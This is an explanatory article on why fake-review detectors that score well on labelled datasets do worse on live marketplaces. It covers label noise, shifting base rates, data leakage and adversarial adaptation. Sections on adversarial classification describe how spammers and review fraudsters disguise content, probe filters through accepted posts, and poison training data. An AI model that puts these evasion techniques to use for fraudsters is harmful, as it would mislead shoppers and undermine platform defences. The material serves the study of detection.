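# Why fake-review detection is harder in a live marketplace than on a fixed labelled dataset

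## What is fake-review detection, and how does a live marketplace differ from a dataset?

Fake-review detection means finding the reviews on a site such as Amazon or Yelp that someone wrote or paid for to mislead readers about a product or business. Platforms do much of this with detectors, software that scores how suspicious reviews, accounts or products are. Researchers usually build and compare detectors on a fixed dataset, a collection of reviews whose contents and labels ("fake" or "genuine") no longer change and whose authors do not respond to the detector. A detector can label about 90% of such a collection correctly and still do badly on a live platform, where reviews keep arriving and the people behind the fakes can see which ones survive.

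### Who pays for, brokers and writes fake reviews

Typically a seller pays, a broker finds people willing to post, and a writer posts, though one person can do all of it. Anyone who does any of these things is a fraudster. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Fake reviews* (2025) gives examples: a trader who asks customers to buy an item with their own money and refunds them once they post a positive review, a broker who runs social media groups to recruit reviewers, and a supplier of software-generated reviews that look like the work of individual customers. The UK ban also covers people who sell help in getting past a platform's detector, so a seller can buy evasion as well as reviews. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2020) reports that fake reviews for a wide range of Amazon products were bought in large private groups on Facebook and elsewhere.

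The refunded customer is hard to classify, because that person really bought the product and may like it. UK law reserves the term "fake review" for reviews not based on a genuine experience, and treats a review that hides a payment as a separate offence, the "concealed incentivised review". The US Federal Trade Commission's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) similarly bans reviews that misrepresent the reviewer's existence or experience, and separately bans paying for reviews that express a particular sentiment. Both kinds of review mislead shoppers, and "fake review" in the broad sense covers both, but they pose quite different detection problems because the refunded customer leaves a real purchase record.

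### What a detector has to go on

Jindal and Liu, in *Opinion Spam and Analysis* (2008), set out the research problem, and their main difficulty has never gone away. The two computer scientists collected 5.8 million Amazon reviews and divided the unwanted ones into deliberately misleading reviews, reviews that discuss only a brand, and non-reviews such as advertisements. A person can recognise the brand-only reviews and the advertisements by reading them. Jindal and Liu labelled 470 by hand and trained a model that separated them from the rest with an AUC of 98.7%. (AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one; guessing gives 50%.)

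Jindal and Liu read a large number of reviews but could not reliably pick out the fakes, since a careful writer can make a fake look like any other review. As a stand-in, they used copies and near-copies posted by different accounts, or by one account on different products, which they took as almost certainly fake. For manufactured products such as electronics, they had 4,488 copied reviews and 218,514 others. A model trained to tell the two groups apart reached an AUC of 78% with every kind of evidence and 63% with the text alone. Their much higher figure, 98.7%, is still cited as if it were the fake-review result. *Fraud Review Detection*, a 2021 survey of the field by Shehnepoor, Togneri and colleagues, reports it for "fraud review detection".

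Copying reviews is a careless form of fraud, so the other 218,514 reviews must have included uncopied fakes. Jindal and Liu knew this and tested the model on uncopied reviews with unusual ratings. It did well on reviewers who repeatedly gave a single brand low ratings, placing 44% of their reviews in the most suspicious tenth. It did worse than random sorting on reviews that rated a product far above its average. Jindal and Liu inferred that such reviews were seldom fake, but the result could equally mean that copied reviews were a poor sample of paid praise.

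Detectors since then have used three kinds of evidence. The first is the text of the reviews, such as two "customers" posting nearly the same paragraph about different kettles. The second is the account's behaviour, such as giving one star to five products from the same brand. The third is the reviewer network, the graph that links products to the accounts that reviewed them. If a humidifier, a phone case and a dog lead share the same thirty reviewers, some of those reviews are probably fake. A researcher behind one network study explained in Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews* that sellers who buy fakes have to buy them from a relatively small number of people, so their products cluster together in the network.

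### Counting the mistakes

Suppose 100 reviews arrive at a platform and 20 of them are fake.

| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Genuine | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The 8 fakes that the detector missed are false negatives. The 4 genuine reviews that it flagged are false positives. Recall is the share of all fakes that the detector catches, 12 out of 20 or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged reviews that are fake, 12 out of 16 or 75%. The base rate is the share of all submitted reviews that are fake, which is 20% here. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, 88 out of 100 or 88%, which is only 8 points higher than a detector that flagged nothing would score.

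The table depends on a threshold, the suspicion score above which the platform removes or hides a review. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the 8 missed fakes but also flag some of the 76 genuine reviews. On a live site, the platform doesn't have this table. It knows only that it flagged 16 reviews and passed 84, and it has to find out which reviews in each group are fake.

### What a fixed dataset takes for granted

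An accuracy score from a fixed dataset is a good guide to performance on a live site only if the labels are correct, the share of reviews that are fake stays constant, missing a fake review does as much harm as flagging a real one, and people who write fake reviews do not change them in response to the detector.

Labels are a problem even when nobody is trying to evade detection. Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses, sorts reviews into "Recommended" and "Not Recommended", and leaves the second group out of a business's rating. Many researchers have used these categories as labels, treating "Not Recommended" reviews as fake. In *Reviews in motion*, Amos, Maio and Mittal (2022) checked how stable the categories were by going back in 2020 to about 200 Chicago businesses whose reviews another team had collected in 2012. Of the reviews present both times, 8.69% had changed category. Yelp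 now recommended 41.3% of those it had not recommended in 2012, and had stopped recommending 3.9% of those it had. A detector trained on the 2012 labels would therefore have been taught to treat many reviews as fake that Yelp later recommended.

Yelp's later verdict may also be wrong. Amos and colleagues repeatedly checked a larger set of Chicago businesses over eleven months and saw more than 1,200 reviews change category at least twice. A review that changes category and then changes back must have had the wrong label at some point. "Not Recommended" also doesn't always mean fake, since Yelp applies it to reviews it considers unreliable or not useful too.

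Email spam researchers mostly escaped this difficulty, because the person who receives a spam message can usually tell, but they faced the other three in full. Tom Fawcett, then at Hewlett-Packard Laboratories, gave an early and unusually complete account of those three in *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2004). He complained that researchers treated spam filtering as a static exercise in sorting texts. By "in vivo" he meant filtering on a real account, where mail arrives over time and a person depends on the result.

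#### The base rate moves

Fawcett had no single mailbox with a year of both spam and genuine mail, so he combined two sources. He took the spam for 2002 from another man's archive, about 146 messages a week, and the genuine messages from his own saved mail, about 12 a week. Spam's weekly share of the combined mail ranged from 67% to 99%. The combined data is a rough substitute for a real mailbox, and such archives probably hold more spam than an ordinary person receives. Fawcett also gives a cleaner example from Kristian Eide, who was testing spam filters and had counted both kinds of mail in his own account for a month. Spam's daily share there ranged from 32% to 90%.

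Reviews show something similar over longer periods. Search Engine Watch's *Yelp on Fake Reviews* (2013) reported an estimate from Luca and Zervas's study *Fake It Till You Make It* that 5% of Yelp reviews were fake in 2006 and 20% in 2013. The study used Yelp's own filter as its proxy for fakes, so some of that rise may reflect a stricter filter. If we take both figures at face value, the detector from the table would still catch 60% of fakes and flag 5% of genuine reviews at the lower rate. Out of 100 reviews, it would catch 3 fakes and wrongly flag nearly 5 genuine ones. Its precision would be 39%, compared with 75% at the 20% rate, with no change to the detector.

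The rate also changes over time, and differently at each business, which an average of 13% across the whole collection doesn't show. K C and Mukherjee (2016), in *On the Temporal Dynamics of Opinion Spamming*, followed 70 popular Chicago restaurants over five years, again using Yelp's filter for the labels. At 49 of them, fake positive reviews began to build up about five months after the first review. At 17 they began after the fourteenth month, and at 4 only after the thirtieth. The fakes tended to rise after genuine ratings fell, possibly because the restaurants were trying to bring their ratings back up.

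#### The two errors have different prices

Spam in the inbox is a slight irritation, but losing a genuine message can be a disaster, and Fawcett argued that any serious evaluation has to count it as one. If a filter loses even a few genuine messages, people go back to searching the spam folder by hand, which defeats the filter's purpose. He also thought that researchers could not know exactly how much harm each error does, because it differs from user to user.

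To see how much the swings in spam matter once errors have prices, he borrowed a formula, the probability cost function (PCF), from Chris Drummond and Robert Holte. With *p* as the share of mail that is spam:

PCF = (*p* × cost of a false negative) ÷ (*p* × cost of a false negative + (1 − *p*) × cost of a false positive)

The PCF is the share of the total damage that would come from missed spam if a filter got every message wrong, so it runs from 0 to 1. If losing a genuine message is ten times as bad as seeing a spam message, the PCF is *p* ÷ (*p* + 10(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of messages that are spam. Eide's daily values of *p* ranged from 0.32 to 0.90, which gives PCFs from 0.04 to 0.47. One person's mail in one month covered nearly half of the conditions a filter could face. The weekly estimates would cover even more, with PCFs from about 0.17 to 0.91.

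Within a range that wide, the better filter on one day can be the worse one on another. In an invented example, a cautious filter misses 30% of spam and loses 1% of genuine mail, while an aggressive one misses 10% and loses 8%. Each missed spam message adds 1 penalty point, and each lost genuine message adds 10. On a day when 32 of 100 messages are spam, the cautious filter gets about 16 points and the aggressive one about 58. On a day when 90 are spam, the cautious filter gets 28 and the aggressive one 17. In a test on a fixed dataset, the proportion of spam in the dataset would determine which filter came out ahead.

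Ten to one is probably the wrong ratio for reviews, though, because a missed fake review misleads anyone who reads it, while a missed spam message bothers only one person. The CMA also considers that removing a genuine negative review may mislead consumers as much as publishing a fake positive one. False positives can harm reviewers and businesses too. Amos and colleagues found an author with 18 reviews that Yelp hid for a time and then restored, and a business whose rating went from 3.5 to 4.5 stars after Yelp re-sorted its reviews. New users may be affected more than others. *Auditing Yelp's Business Ranking and Review Recommendation Through the Lens of Fairness* (2023) found that Yelp was less likely to recommend reviews by people with few friends and few earlier reviews on the site, after allowing for review length, spelling, sentiment and the estimated likelihood that the review was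 fake.

#### Reviews change, and some of them change because of the detector

Concept drift is any change over time in what fake or genuine reviews look like, and much of it has nothing to do with detectors. Amos and colleagues looked at 20 Yelp reviews from before March 2020 and 20 later ones, all containing the word "mask". The word referred to covering up a taste or smell in 16 of the earlier reviews and to COVID-19 in all of the later ones. Spam also drifts. Fawcett tested weekly word counts from 2002 for sudden bursts and found that "nigeria" and "lagos" surged together in one week of May, when a money-transfer scam was going round, and that "christmas" surged around Christmas. The restaurants that bought praise after bad reviews also caused drift, since they deliberately changed the mix of reviews, but they did so in response to their customers rather than to detectors.

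Adversarial adaptation is drift that fraudsters cause on purpose in response to the detector. Once email filters began to search for "viagra", spammers wrote "v.ia.g.ra". They also put invisible formatting code inside words, and when filters began to weigh all the words in a message, spammers padded their messages with ordinary English. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, identify three characteristics of this drift: only the malicious examples change, the change depends on the detector in use, and the change is meant to make that detector fail. The same fraudsters could therefore adapt differently on two platforms that use different detectors.

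Changes in spam's topics and spammers' responses to filters are easier to define than to tell apart in practice. Fawcett used a statistical test to show that topics changed, but he had only examples of spammers adapting to filters and did not measure how often they did so. We therefore can't tell from his paper how much of the change in spam was a response to filters.

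## Why do detectors score so well on labelled datasets?

A detector's score on a fixed dataset measures how often it agrees with the dataset's labels. The method used to label reviews as "fake" can make detection much easier than it is on a real site, even if fraudsters there never react to the detector.

### Where the labels come from

Researchers have obtained labelled reviews mainly by paying people to write fakes, treating duplicated reviews as fake, asking people to judge which reviews are fake, or using the results of a platform's own filter.

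Jindal and Liu used duplicate reviews as their examples of fakes. Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, objected that copied reviews are unlikely to be typical of fakes and that ordinary plagiarism software could probably find them. Duplication doesn't prove fraud either. Amos and colleagues found duplicates in their Yelp data and noted that an author might have submitted the same review twice.

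Human judges do little better than guessing at spotting fake reviews. Ott and colleagues gave 160 hotel reviews, half of them fake, to three students, who got 62%, 57% and 53% right. One student called fewer than 12% of the reviews fake. The three hardly agreed with each other, scoring 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A detector trained on judgments like these would mostly learn to reproduce readers' hunches.

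Better evidence exists, but only in small amounts. Amos and colleagues mention researchers who worked from leaked records of fake reviewers or posed as customers of people selling reviews. Those fakes are real, but they come only from sellers who were exposed. Most of the well-known scores come from tests on commissioned fakes or on reviews labelled by Yelp's filter.

### Fakes written to order

Ott and colleagues paid people to write fake reviews so that they could be sure the reviews were fake. They offered one dollar per review on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. They asked each worker to imagine working in a hotel's marketing department, for a boss who wanted a realistic, positive review that seemed to come from a customer. Four hundred workers wrote one review each, 20 for each of 20 popular Chicago hotels.

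The "genuine" labels are an informed guess. The team started with 6,977 TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels and kept five-star English reviews of at least 150 characters. They then dropped those by first-time authors as more likely to be fake, and picked 400 of the remaining 2,124 to match the fakes in length.

A standard classifier using only words and pairs of adjacent words labelled 89.6% of the 800 reviews correctly. "Floor", "bathroom", "small" and "location" pointed to a genuine review, while "husband", "vacation", "luxury" and "Chicago" pointed to a fake. Ott and colleagues connected this with research suggesting that liars struggle to invent spatial detail. A simpler possible explanation is that the workers were writing with the hotel's website in front of them, and it is hard to learn from a website how small a bathroom is.

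The two halves also differed in who wrote them. The fakes came from Mechanical Turk workers, and the genuine reviews came from people with a history of posting on TripAdvisor. A classifier could score well by telling those two groups apart, even if it detected nothing about honesty.

Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2022), in *Confounds and overestimations in fake review detection*, measured how much such differences affect detectors' scores. They recruited 1,169 people to write smartphone reviews. Some owners reviewed their phones honestly, other owners wrote the opposite of what they thought, and people who didn't own the phones made reviews up. They then added Amazon reviews by verified buyers, matched as closely as possible by phone and rating. By choosing which groups to compare, they could add one difference at a time.

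| How the fake and genuine reviews differed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Honesty only | 60–70% |
| Honesty and owning the phone | 66–74% |
| Honesty and where the review came from | 84–87% |
| All three | about 88% |

The set-up in the last row resembles Ott's, and its score is close to Ott's. When the reviews differed only in honesty, the score was 60–70%, so most of the last row's advantage over guessing came from the other differences, mainly the source of the reviews. The exact split could be different for hotels, and Soldner's writers were not promoting a business.

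Ott's reviews and a later batch of negative ones have become a standard test. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, found that 74 of 289 reports on detecting deception from text used these datasets. They warn that the different origins of the fake and genuine reviews may have inflated the results.

### The same method on Yelp

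Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013), in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, tried Ott's method on reviews from a working site. They collected 5,678 reviews of 85 hotels and 58,517 reviews of 130 restaurants in the Chicago area. They counted as fake the reviews that Yelp's filter had set aside, about 14% of the total.

On samples with equal numbers of fake and genuine reviews, a classifier using word pairs was 67.8% accurate for restaurants and 64.4% for hotels. Keeping only four- and five-star reviews of popular hotels, to match Ott's conditions, gave 67.6% at best. The same implementation scored 88.8% on Ott's own data, so a faulty reconstruction of the method doesn't explain the lower scores.

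When fakes made up their natural share of the reviews, Mukherjee and colleagues' classifier had an F1 of 31.9% for hotels and 32.2% for restaurants. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*), and is high only when both are high. The classifier scored only about 7 percentage points higher than flagging every review, which would give a recall of 100%, a precision of 14% and an F1 of about 25%.

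The commissioned fakes were also poor training data. A classifier trained on them was 52.7% to 54.9% accurate when tested on equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered Yelp hotel reviews, and it caught only about a third of the filtered ones.

To find out why, Mukherjee and colleagues compared the words in the two kinds of review, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Imagine putting all the words from the fake reviews in one pile and all the words from the genuine reviews in another. Toss a coin to choose a pile, and draw one word from it. The divergence is the average amount of information, in bits, that this word gives about which pile it came from. It is 0 if both piles use every word equally often, and 1 if they have no words in common. With *F*(*w*) and *N*(*w*) as the frequency of word *w* in the fake and genuine piles, and *M*(*w*) as the average of the two:

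JS = ½ Σ *F*(*w*) log₂(*F*(*w*) ÷ *M*(*w*)) + ½ Σ *N*(*w*) log₂(*N*(*w*) ÷ *M*(*w*))

The divergence was 0.274 for Ott's reviews, 0.118 for Yelp's hotel reviews and 0.096 for its restaurant reviews. Words in Ott's dataset were therefore more than twice as informative, and its fakes averaged 116 words, which gives a detector many clues to combine. Ott's dataset is small, and small samples exaggerate the divergence because a rare word may appear only in the fake reviews, or only in the genuine ones, by chance. But the divergence was only 0.125 for Yelp's popular hotels, a subset with just 416 fakes.

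Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that the Mechanical Turk workers were poor at faking reviews because they knew little about the hotels and had little reason to try hard for a dollar. They believed that Yelp's fraudsters wrote much as real customers do and were detectable only because they overused a few words, such as "us", "price", "feel" and "nice".

Wrong labels would produce much the same result, though. If Yelp's filter had put many genuine reviews in the "fake" pile, the divergence would shrink. Mukherjee and colleagues raised this possibility themselves, and the word counts don't rule it out. Better support for their view comes from a study, described by Soldner and colleagues, that didn't use Yelp's filter. It compared commissioned book reviews with fakes that journalists had exposed on Amazon, and those two kinds of fake also differed.

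### Does the 86% measure fraud or Yelp's filter?

Mukherjee and colleagues did much better with behaviour. For each account they measured:

- the most reviews it had posted in one day
- the share of its reviews that gave four or five stars
- the average length of its reviews
- how far its ratings strayed from other people's ratings of the same business
- how similar its two most similar reviews were

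Three quarters of the accounts with filtered reviews had posted six or more reviews in a single day, while 90% of the other accounts had never posted more than three in a day. Measures of posting behaviour like this one gave an accuracy of about 83% on their own. Adding word pairs raised it to 84.8% for hotels and 86.1% for restaurants.

The 86% measures agreement with Yelp's filter. If the filter looks at how accounts behave, the classifier may just have learned part of Yelp's method. Mukherjee and colleagues inferred from their result that Yelp probably does use behaviour, and Amos and colleagues' data support this. Among reviewers with at least one reclassified review, about 95% of pairs of reviews by the same person had the same verdict, as expected if Yelp largely judges the account. Yelp also suggests that it considers how established a reviewer is.

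A classifier can agree perfectly with a platform's filter and still miss many fake reviews. On the invented platform from the previous section, the detector flagged 12 of 20 fakes and 4 of 80 genuine reviews. If a researcher used those decisions as labels, a classifier that copied the detector exactly would score 100% while missing 8 of the 20 fakes. One that judged every review correctly would score 88%, because it would disagree with the labels on those 8 fakes and on the 4 genuine reviews that the detector flagged.

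Mukherjee and colleagues left out friend counts and "useful" votes, because a review that Yelp hides will collect fewer of them. This keeps the filter's decisions from affecting the measures, but the filter may still have used the remaining measures to decide which reviews to hide. They also argued that genuine customers seldom behave the way the filtered reviewers did, and that Yelp would not have kept an ineffective filter for seven years. Both arguments are plausible and make it likely that the filter catches a good deal of fraud, but neither gives an error rate.

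The 86% also comes from samples that were half fake. For restaurants, precision was 84.1% and recall 87.3%, so the classifier wrongly flagged about 16.5% of the unfiltered reviews. If recall and this false-positive rate held when fakes made up their natural share of 14.3% of reviews, precision would fall to about 47%, and more than half of the flagged reviews would be ones that Yelp had let through.

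### What happens to the labels later

The businesses that Amos and colleagues revisited in 2020 were the ones in Mukherjee's dataset, so their findings bear directly on these labels. For reviews present both times, the counts were:

| | Recommended in 2012 | Not Recommended in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended in 2020 | 56,048 | 3,566 |
| Not Recommended in 2020 | 2,249 | 5,059 |

The 41.3% and 3.9% in the previous section come from these counts. Suppose that a detector reproduced Yelp's 2012 labels perfectly, and that someone graded it using the 2020 labels as "ground truth", the term researchers use for labels they take to be correct. Its accuracy would be 91.3%, but a detector that flagged nothing would score 89.1%. Its precision would be 58.7%, its recall 69.2% and its F1 63.5%, so Yelp's 2012 labels would make a mediocre detector when judged against its 2020 labels.

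The later verdicts may also be wrong, and the comparison leaves out reviews that had disappeared by 2020. Yelp may have removed some of those for breaking its rules. If they included the most blatant fakes, the comparison would understate how accurate the 2012 labels were.

Among reviews that Yelp did not recommend in 2012, the newer ones were more likely to have gained a recommendation by 2020. Amos and colleagues think that Yelp is wary of new reviewers and becomes more willing to recommend their reviews as they establish themselves. Some of the 2012 "fakes" may therefore have been labelled that way because their reviewers were new to Yelp, and a detector trained on them would learn to flag newcomers' reviews.

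### How random splits leak information

Even with perfect labels, the test can be too easy. Researchers train a detector on one part of a dataset and test it on the rest, usually dividing the reviews at random. But reviews aren't independent, because one person often writes several, a business attracts many, and those from the same month have a lot in common. A random split puts related reviews in both parts, so the training data contain hints about the test, a problem statisticians call leakage.

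A detector can score well on a labelled dataset partly by recognising accounts it saw in training. Mukherjee's restaurant data contain 58,517 reviews by 35,593 people. The team used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. If the author of a test review wrote one other review in the dataset, a random division puts that review in the training data 80% of the time. If the author wrote two others, at least one is in the training data 96% of the time. An author's reviews all have the same behaviour scores, because those belong to the account, and they usually have the same label. A flexible enough classifier can therefore recognise the account and repeat the label. Mukherjee's classifier was a simple linear one, so memorising accounts probably added little to the 86%, but large neural networks can memorise far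 more.

Products can leak between training and test data in a similar way. Suppose a restaurant buys 40 fakes, all praising the same chef by name. A random 80/20 split puts about 32 of them in the training data, and the classifier can catch the other 8 by the chef's name. That name wouldn't help it catch fakes for another restaurant. Ott and colleagues tested only on hotels absent from the training data, and each paid worker wrote only one review, so leakage of hotels or paid writers can't explain their 89.6%.

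Tests on labelled datasets can give a detector information from the future in two ways. With a random split, the classifier trains on reviews from every period covered by the test, so the test includes no unfamiliar events or new sales campaigns. Training on older reviews and testing on newer ones removes this advantage. Researchers also compute behaviour scores from an account's whole record, so an account's first review may get a high suspicion score because of a burst of posting two years later. A live detector would not have had that information when the review arrived.

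*Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026), a study of predicting how soon programmers will delete a line of software, shows how large the effect can be in another field. The score was the share of pairs of lines a model put in the right order, where guessing gives 0.5. It was 0.83 when the researchers split the lines by file, about 0.75 when they kept together all the lines a programmer had added in a single change, and 0.72 when they trained on the past and tested on the future. Lines added together tend to disappear together, much as reviews from one campaign might, though the size of the effect for reviews could be quite different.

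Random splits are also common in related research on systems that recommend products or films. *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation* (2020) reviewed 85 papers on these systems and found that 53.7% split their data at random, while only 12.3% split it at a point in time.

### High scores in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still report scores above 90%, often on the same kinds of labels. *Cutting-Edge Techniques for Detecting Fake Reviews* (Vayadande, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) lists accuracies of up to 97.7% and calls the labels from Yelp's filter "near ground truth".

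In *A Hybrid RAG Framework for Deceptive Review Detection*, Kostin, Díaz García and Gutiérrez-Batista (2026) trained a detector on both Ott's commissioned reviews and restaurant reviews with Yelp's filter labels. It passes doubtful cases to a language model, along with similar reviews from a Yelp collection. Their headline F1 is 90%, on a random test sample from a collection in which half the reviews were fake, all written by software. They got this result after training the detector further on 2,264 reviews from the same collection. Without that training, F1 was 54%.

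Kostin and colleagues also tested the detector on a set of hotel reviews of which only 10% were fake. After further training on a random 60% of these, the detector had an F1 of 34% on the rest. It missed two thirds of the fakes, and about two thirds of the reviews it flagged were genuine. Its accuracy was 86%, lower than the 90% it would have scored by flagging nothing. They say the system should not be used alone in such conditions.

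Harris used a stricter split in *Exploring Transformer Models and Domain Adaptation for Detecting Opinion Spam in Reviews*, training language models on Yelp reviews of Chicago restaurants and testing them on 50,583 Yelp reviews of San Francisco hotels, collected in 2024. The best model reached an AUC of 92.7%. Changing the city and the type of business removes most of the leakage through shared authors and products. But both sets of labels came from Yelp's filter, which Harris gives as one reason for the good result.

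Two of Harris's other results are hard to explain. Training on Ott's commissioned reviews gave an AUC of 90.4%, although Mukherjee's classifier had learned almost nothing useful for Yelp from the same source. Newer models may explain some of the difference, and so may the choice of measure, since a detector with a badly placed threshold can have a high AUC but poor accuracy. More strangely, a model trained to tell Reuters reports from stories on unreliable news sites reached 81.2% on the hotel reviews, although it had not been trained on any fake reviews. Perhaps it learned some general feature of style or length that happens to correlate with Yelp's verdicts.

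Loconte and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 24% of models on a separate dataset, where accuracy was up to 4.7 percentage points lower on average. These figures cover all kinds of written deception. Accuracy probably falls further for reviews on a live site, because a second dataset can share the flaws of the first, as Harris's two Yelp collections do.

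## How does using a detector change the reviews it has to judge?

Nobody wrote the reviews in the previous section to evade the detectors that judged them. Some of Yelp's fraudsters were probably trying to beat Yelp's own filter, but they couldn't have known about the classifier that Mukherjee and colleagues later trained on their reviews. Once a platform uses a detector to remove reviews, each removal costs a fraudster money, so fraudsters have a reason to change whatever gave the review away. Researchers have modelled this contest mathematically since at least 2004, when their main concern was email spam.

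### Spam filtering as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a spammer and the operator of a filter. The spammer can alter spam but not other people's genuine mail. The spammer gains a fixed amount for each spam message that gets through and loses some for each alteration, perhaps because a reworded advertisement sells less. The operator gains from correct decisions and loses from wrong ones, and loses much more by blocking a genuine message than by missing spam.

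The filter is a naive Bayes classifier, which gives each word a score and adds the scores up:

score of word *w* = ln(*P*(*w* in spam) ÷ *P*(*w* in genuine mail))

The filter blocks a message if its total score exceeds a threshold. Dalvi and colleagues call the lowest-cost set of changes that brings a blocked message down to the threshold its "minimum cost camouflage". Suppose a message is 6 points over. Adding "meeting" would take off 4 points, "attached" 3 and "thanks" 1, and each added word costs one unit. The minimum cost camouflage is to add "meeting" and "attached", for 2 units. The spammer adds both words if getting through is worth more than 2 units, and otherwise sends the message unaltered.

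The operator then makes a counter-move by working backwards. For each message *x′* that arrives, the filter considers every spam message *x* that the spammer would have turned into *x′*, and adds up how common those originals are:

*P*(*x′* arrives as spam) = Σ *P*(*x* in untouched spam)

If the spammer would also send *x′* unchanged, the sum includes the probability of *x′* itself. An innocent-looking message can then count as probable spam because a lot of spam would end up looking exactly like it.

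In this game, the spammer knows every word's score, the threshold and all the costs, but believes the operator isn't expecting a disguise. The operator knows the spammer's costs and earnings, assumes the spammer always picks the cheapest disguise, and has training mail that no spammer has tampered with.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the model on 2,412 genuine messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Their simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to a message or, in another version, replace up to 20 words with synonyms.

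| Filter and spam | Spam missed (of 481) | Genuine mail blocked (of 2,412) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, unaltered spam | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, added words | 481 | 2 |
| Filter expecting added words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary filter, synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Filter expecting synonyms | 164 | 1 |

Adding twenty words to spam messages cut the ordinary filter's recall from about 80% to zero. A filter that anticipated this strategy missed only 93 messages, but that result probably overstates how well it would work in practice, because the operator knew the spammer's exact costs and the spammer followed the predicted strategy without deviating. A spammer who chose words that cost slightly more to add might have evaded it.

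Dalvi and colleagues also ran repeated rounds in which both the spammer and the filter relearned after each one. The results never settled, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. When the spammer added the words that most suggested a legitimate message, those words became common in spam and the filter stopped counting them as signs of legitimacy. The spammer then dropped them, they became rare in spam again, and the next filter went back to counting them. Dalvi and colleagues point out that ordinary methods for handling concept drift don't solve this, because they allow the data to change over time but not in response to the classifier.

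### What fraudsters can learn from removals

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that spammers know the filter perfectly, and studied a spammer who can only send test messages to an account and see which ones arrive. This spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and looks for a small change that gets spam through. Finding one takes much less information than reconstructing the whole filter.

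Their main results concern linear filters, which add up weighted features and block anything above a threshold, as naive Bayes does. If the features vary continuously, the spammer can get as close as desired to the smallest change that evades the filter. If each feature is either present or absent, like a word, and all changes count equally, the spammer can find a disguise that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. In both cases the number of tests grows only polynomially with the number of features, which in practice usually means a feasible number. With present-or-absent features, working out whether a given feature ever affects the filter's decision can be computationally intractable, but the spammer can find a good disguise without knowing this. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* later extended the result to a broader class of detectors, for which the spammer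 also doesn't need to reconstruct the detector's rule.

Lowd and Meek then trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand, and simulated the attack 1,000 times for each filter and word list. With a list of 1,000 common English words, the median attack took about 25,000 tests against the first filter and 10,000 against the second. The median disguise changed 34 words for the first filter and 12 for the second, typically about 11% more than the minimum needed. These medians exclude runs that failed at the start because the simulated spammer couldn't find any feature that changed the filter's decision. Across all the word lists, that happened in 16% of runs against the first filter and 28% against the second.

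On a review site, every posted review can serve as a test of the detector, because anyone can see whether it stays up. Ten thousand tests would be hard to run, since each needs an account and the fraudster may lose that account if the review is caught. But a broker who posts for hundreds of sellers collects such results through ordinary business, and Lowd and Meek thought that knowledge of the field could greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Yelp also lets people read the reviews it doesn't recommend, so fraudsters can see its verdicts on other people's reviews. Mukherjee and colleagues trained a classifier that imitated those verdicts fairly well, and fraudsters could presumably learn as much from the same pages.

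Lowd and Meek left open what an attacker can learn by observation alone, and whether knowledge that defeats a filter today would still work after the operator retrains it.

### Attacks on the training data

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, classified attacks in a way that security researchers still use. A *causative* attack changes the data from which a detector learns. An *exploratory* attack exploits weaknesses in the finished detector without altering its training, as Lowd and Meek's spammer does. Either kind can aim to cause false negatives (an *integrity* attack) or false positives (an *availability* attack), and can target one message or a whole class of them.

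Rewording a fake review until it gets past the detector is an exploratory integrity attack. Posting harmless reviews full of the phrases planned for next month's campaign, so that the retrained detector treats those phrases as normal, is a causative integrity attack. Getting a detector to associate a rival's genuine praise with fraud would be a causative availability attack. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) reported in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that known real-world attacks on spam filters tended to be exploratory integrity attacks, although their own experiments showed that poisoning a spam filter's training data could also work.

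When a platform retrains on its own live reviews, an exploratory attack, which tries to evade the detector, can also become a causative one, which corrupts its training. A fake that gets through may enter the next training set labelled "genuine", even if the fraudster only wanted to get it published. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes a similar risk in payment fraud, where bad data can enter retraining before anyone discovers it. It also warns that evasion can leave the overall pattern of transactions looking normal, so monitoring that pattern doesn't reveal the problem. Barreno and colleagues assumed that the operator has some way of getting true labels, which is a much safer assumption for spam than for reviews.

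### The cost of a disguise

In Dalvi's model, the spammer is always malicious. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues wanted a model that also covered ordinary people responding to incentives (*Strategic Classification*, 2015). For example, if a school found that pupils with many books at home did well and began admitting pupils on that basis, parents could buy books and leave them unread.

In their game, two players called Jury and Contestant move in turn. Jury publishes a classifier, then Contestant can change some features, at a cost, before Jury classifies them. Jury's payoff is the share of its decisions that are correct for the *original* features. Contestant gets 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, minus the cost of the changes, so it will accept a cost of up to 2 to turn a rejection into an acceptance. Contestant knows the classifier, and Jury knows the costs and has some correctly labelled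 examples. Jury has to anticipate Contestant's response before publishing the classifier, unlike Dalvi's operator, who reacts to a disguise the spammer has already chosen.

The central result applies when each possible set of features *x* has a price *g*(*x*), and moving from *x* to *y* costs the difference:

cost = max(0, *g*(*y*) − *g*(*x*))

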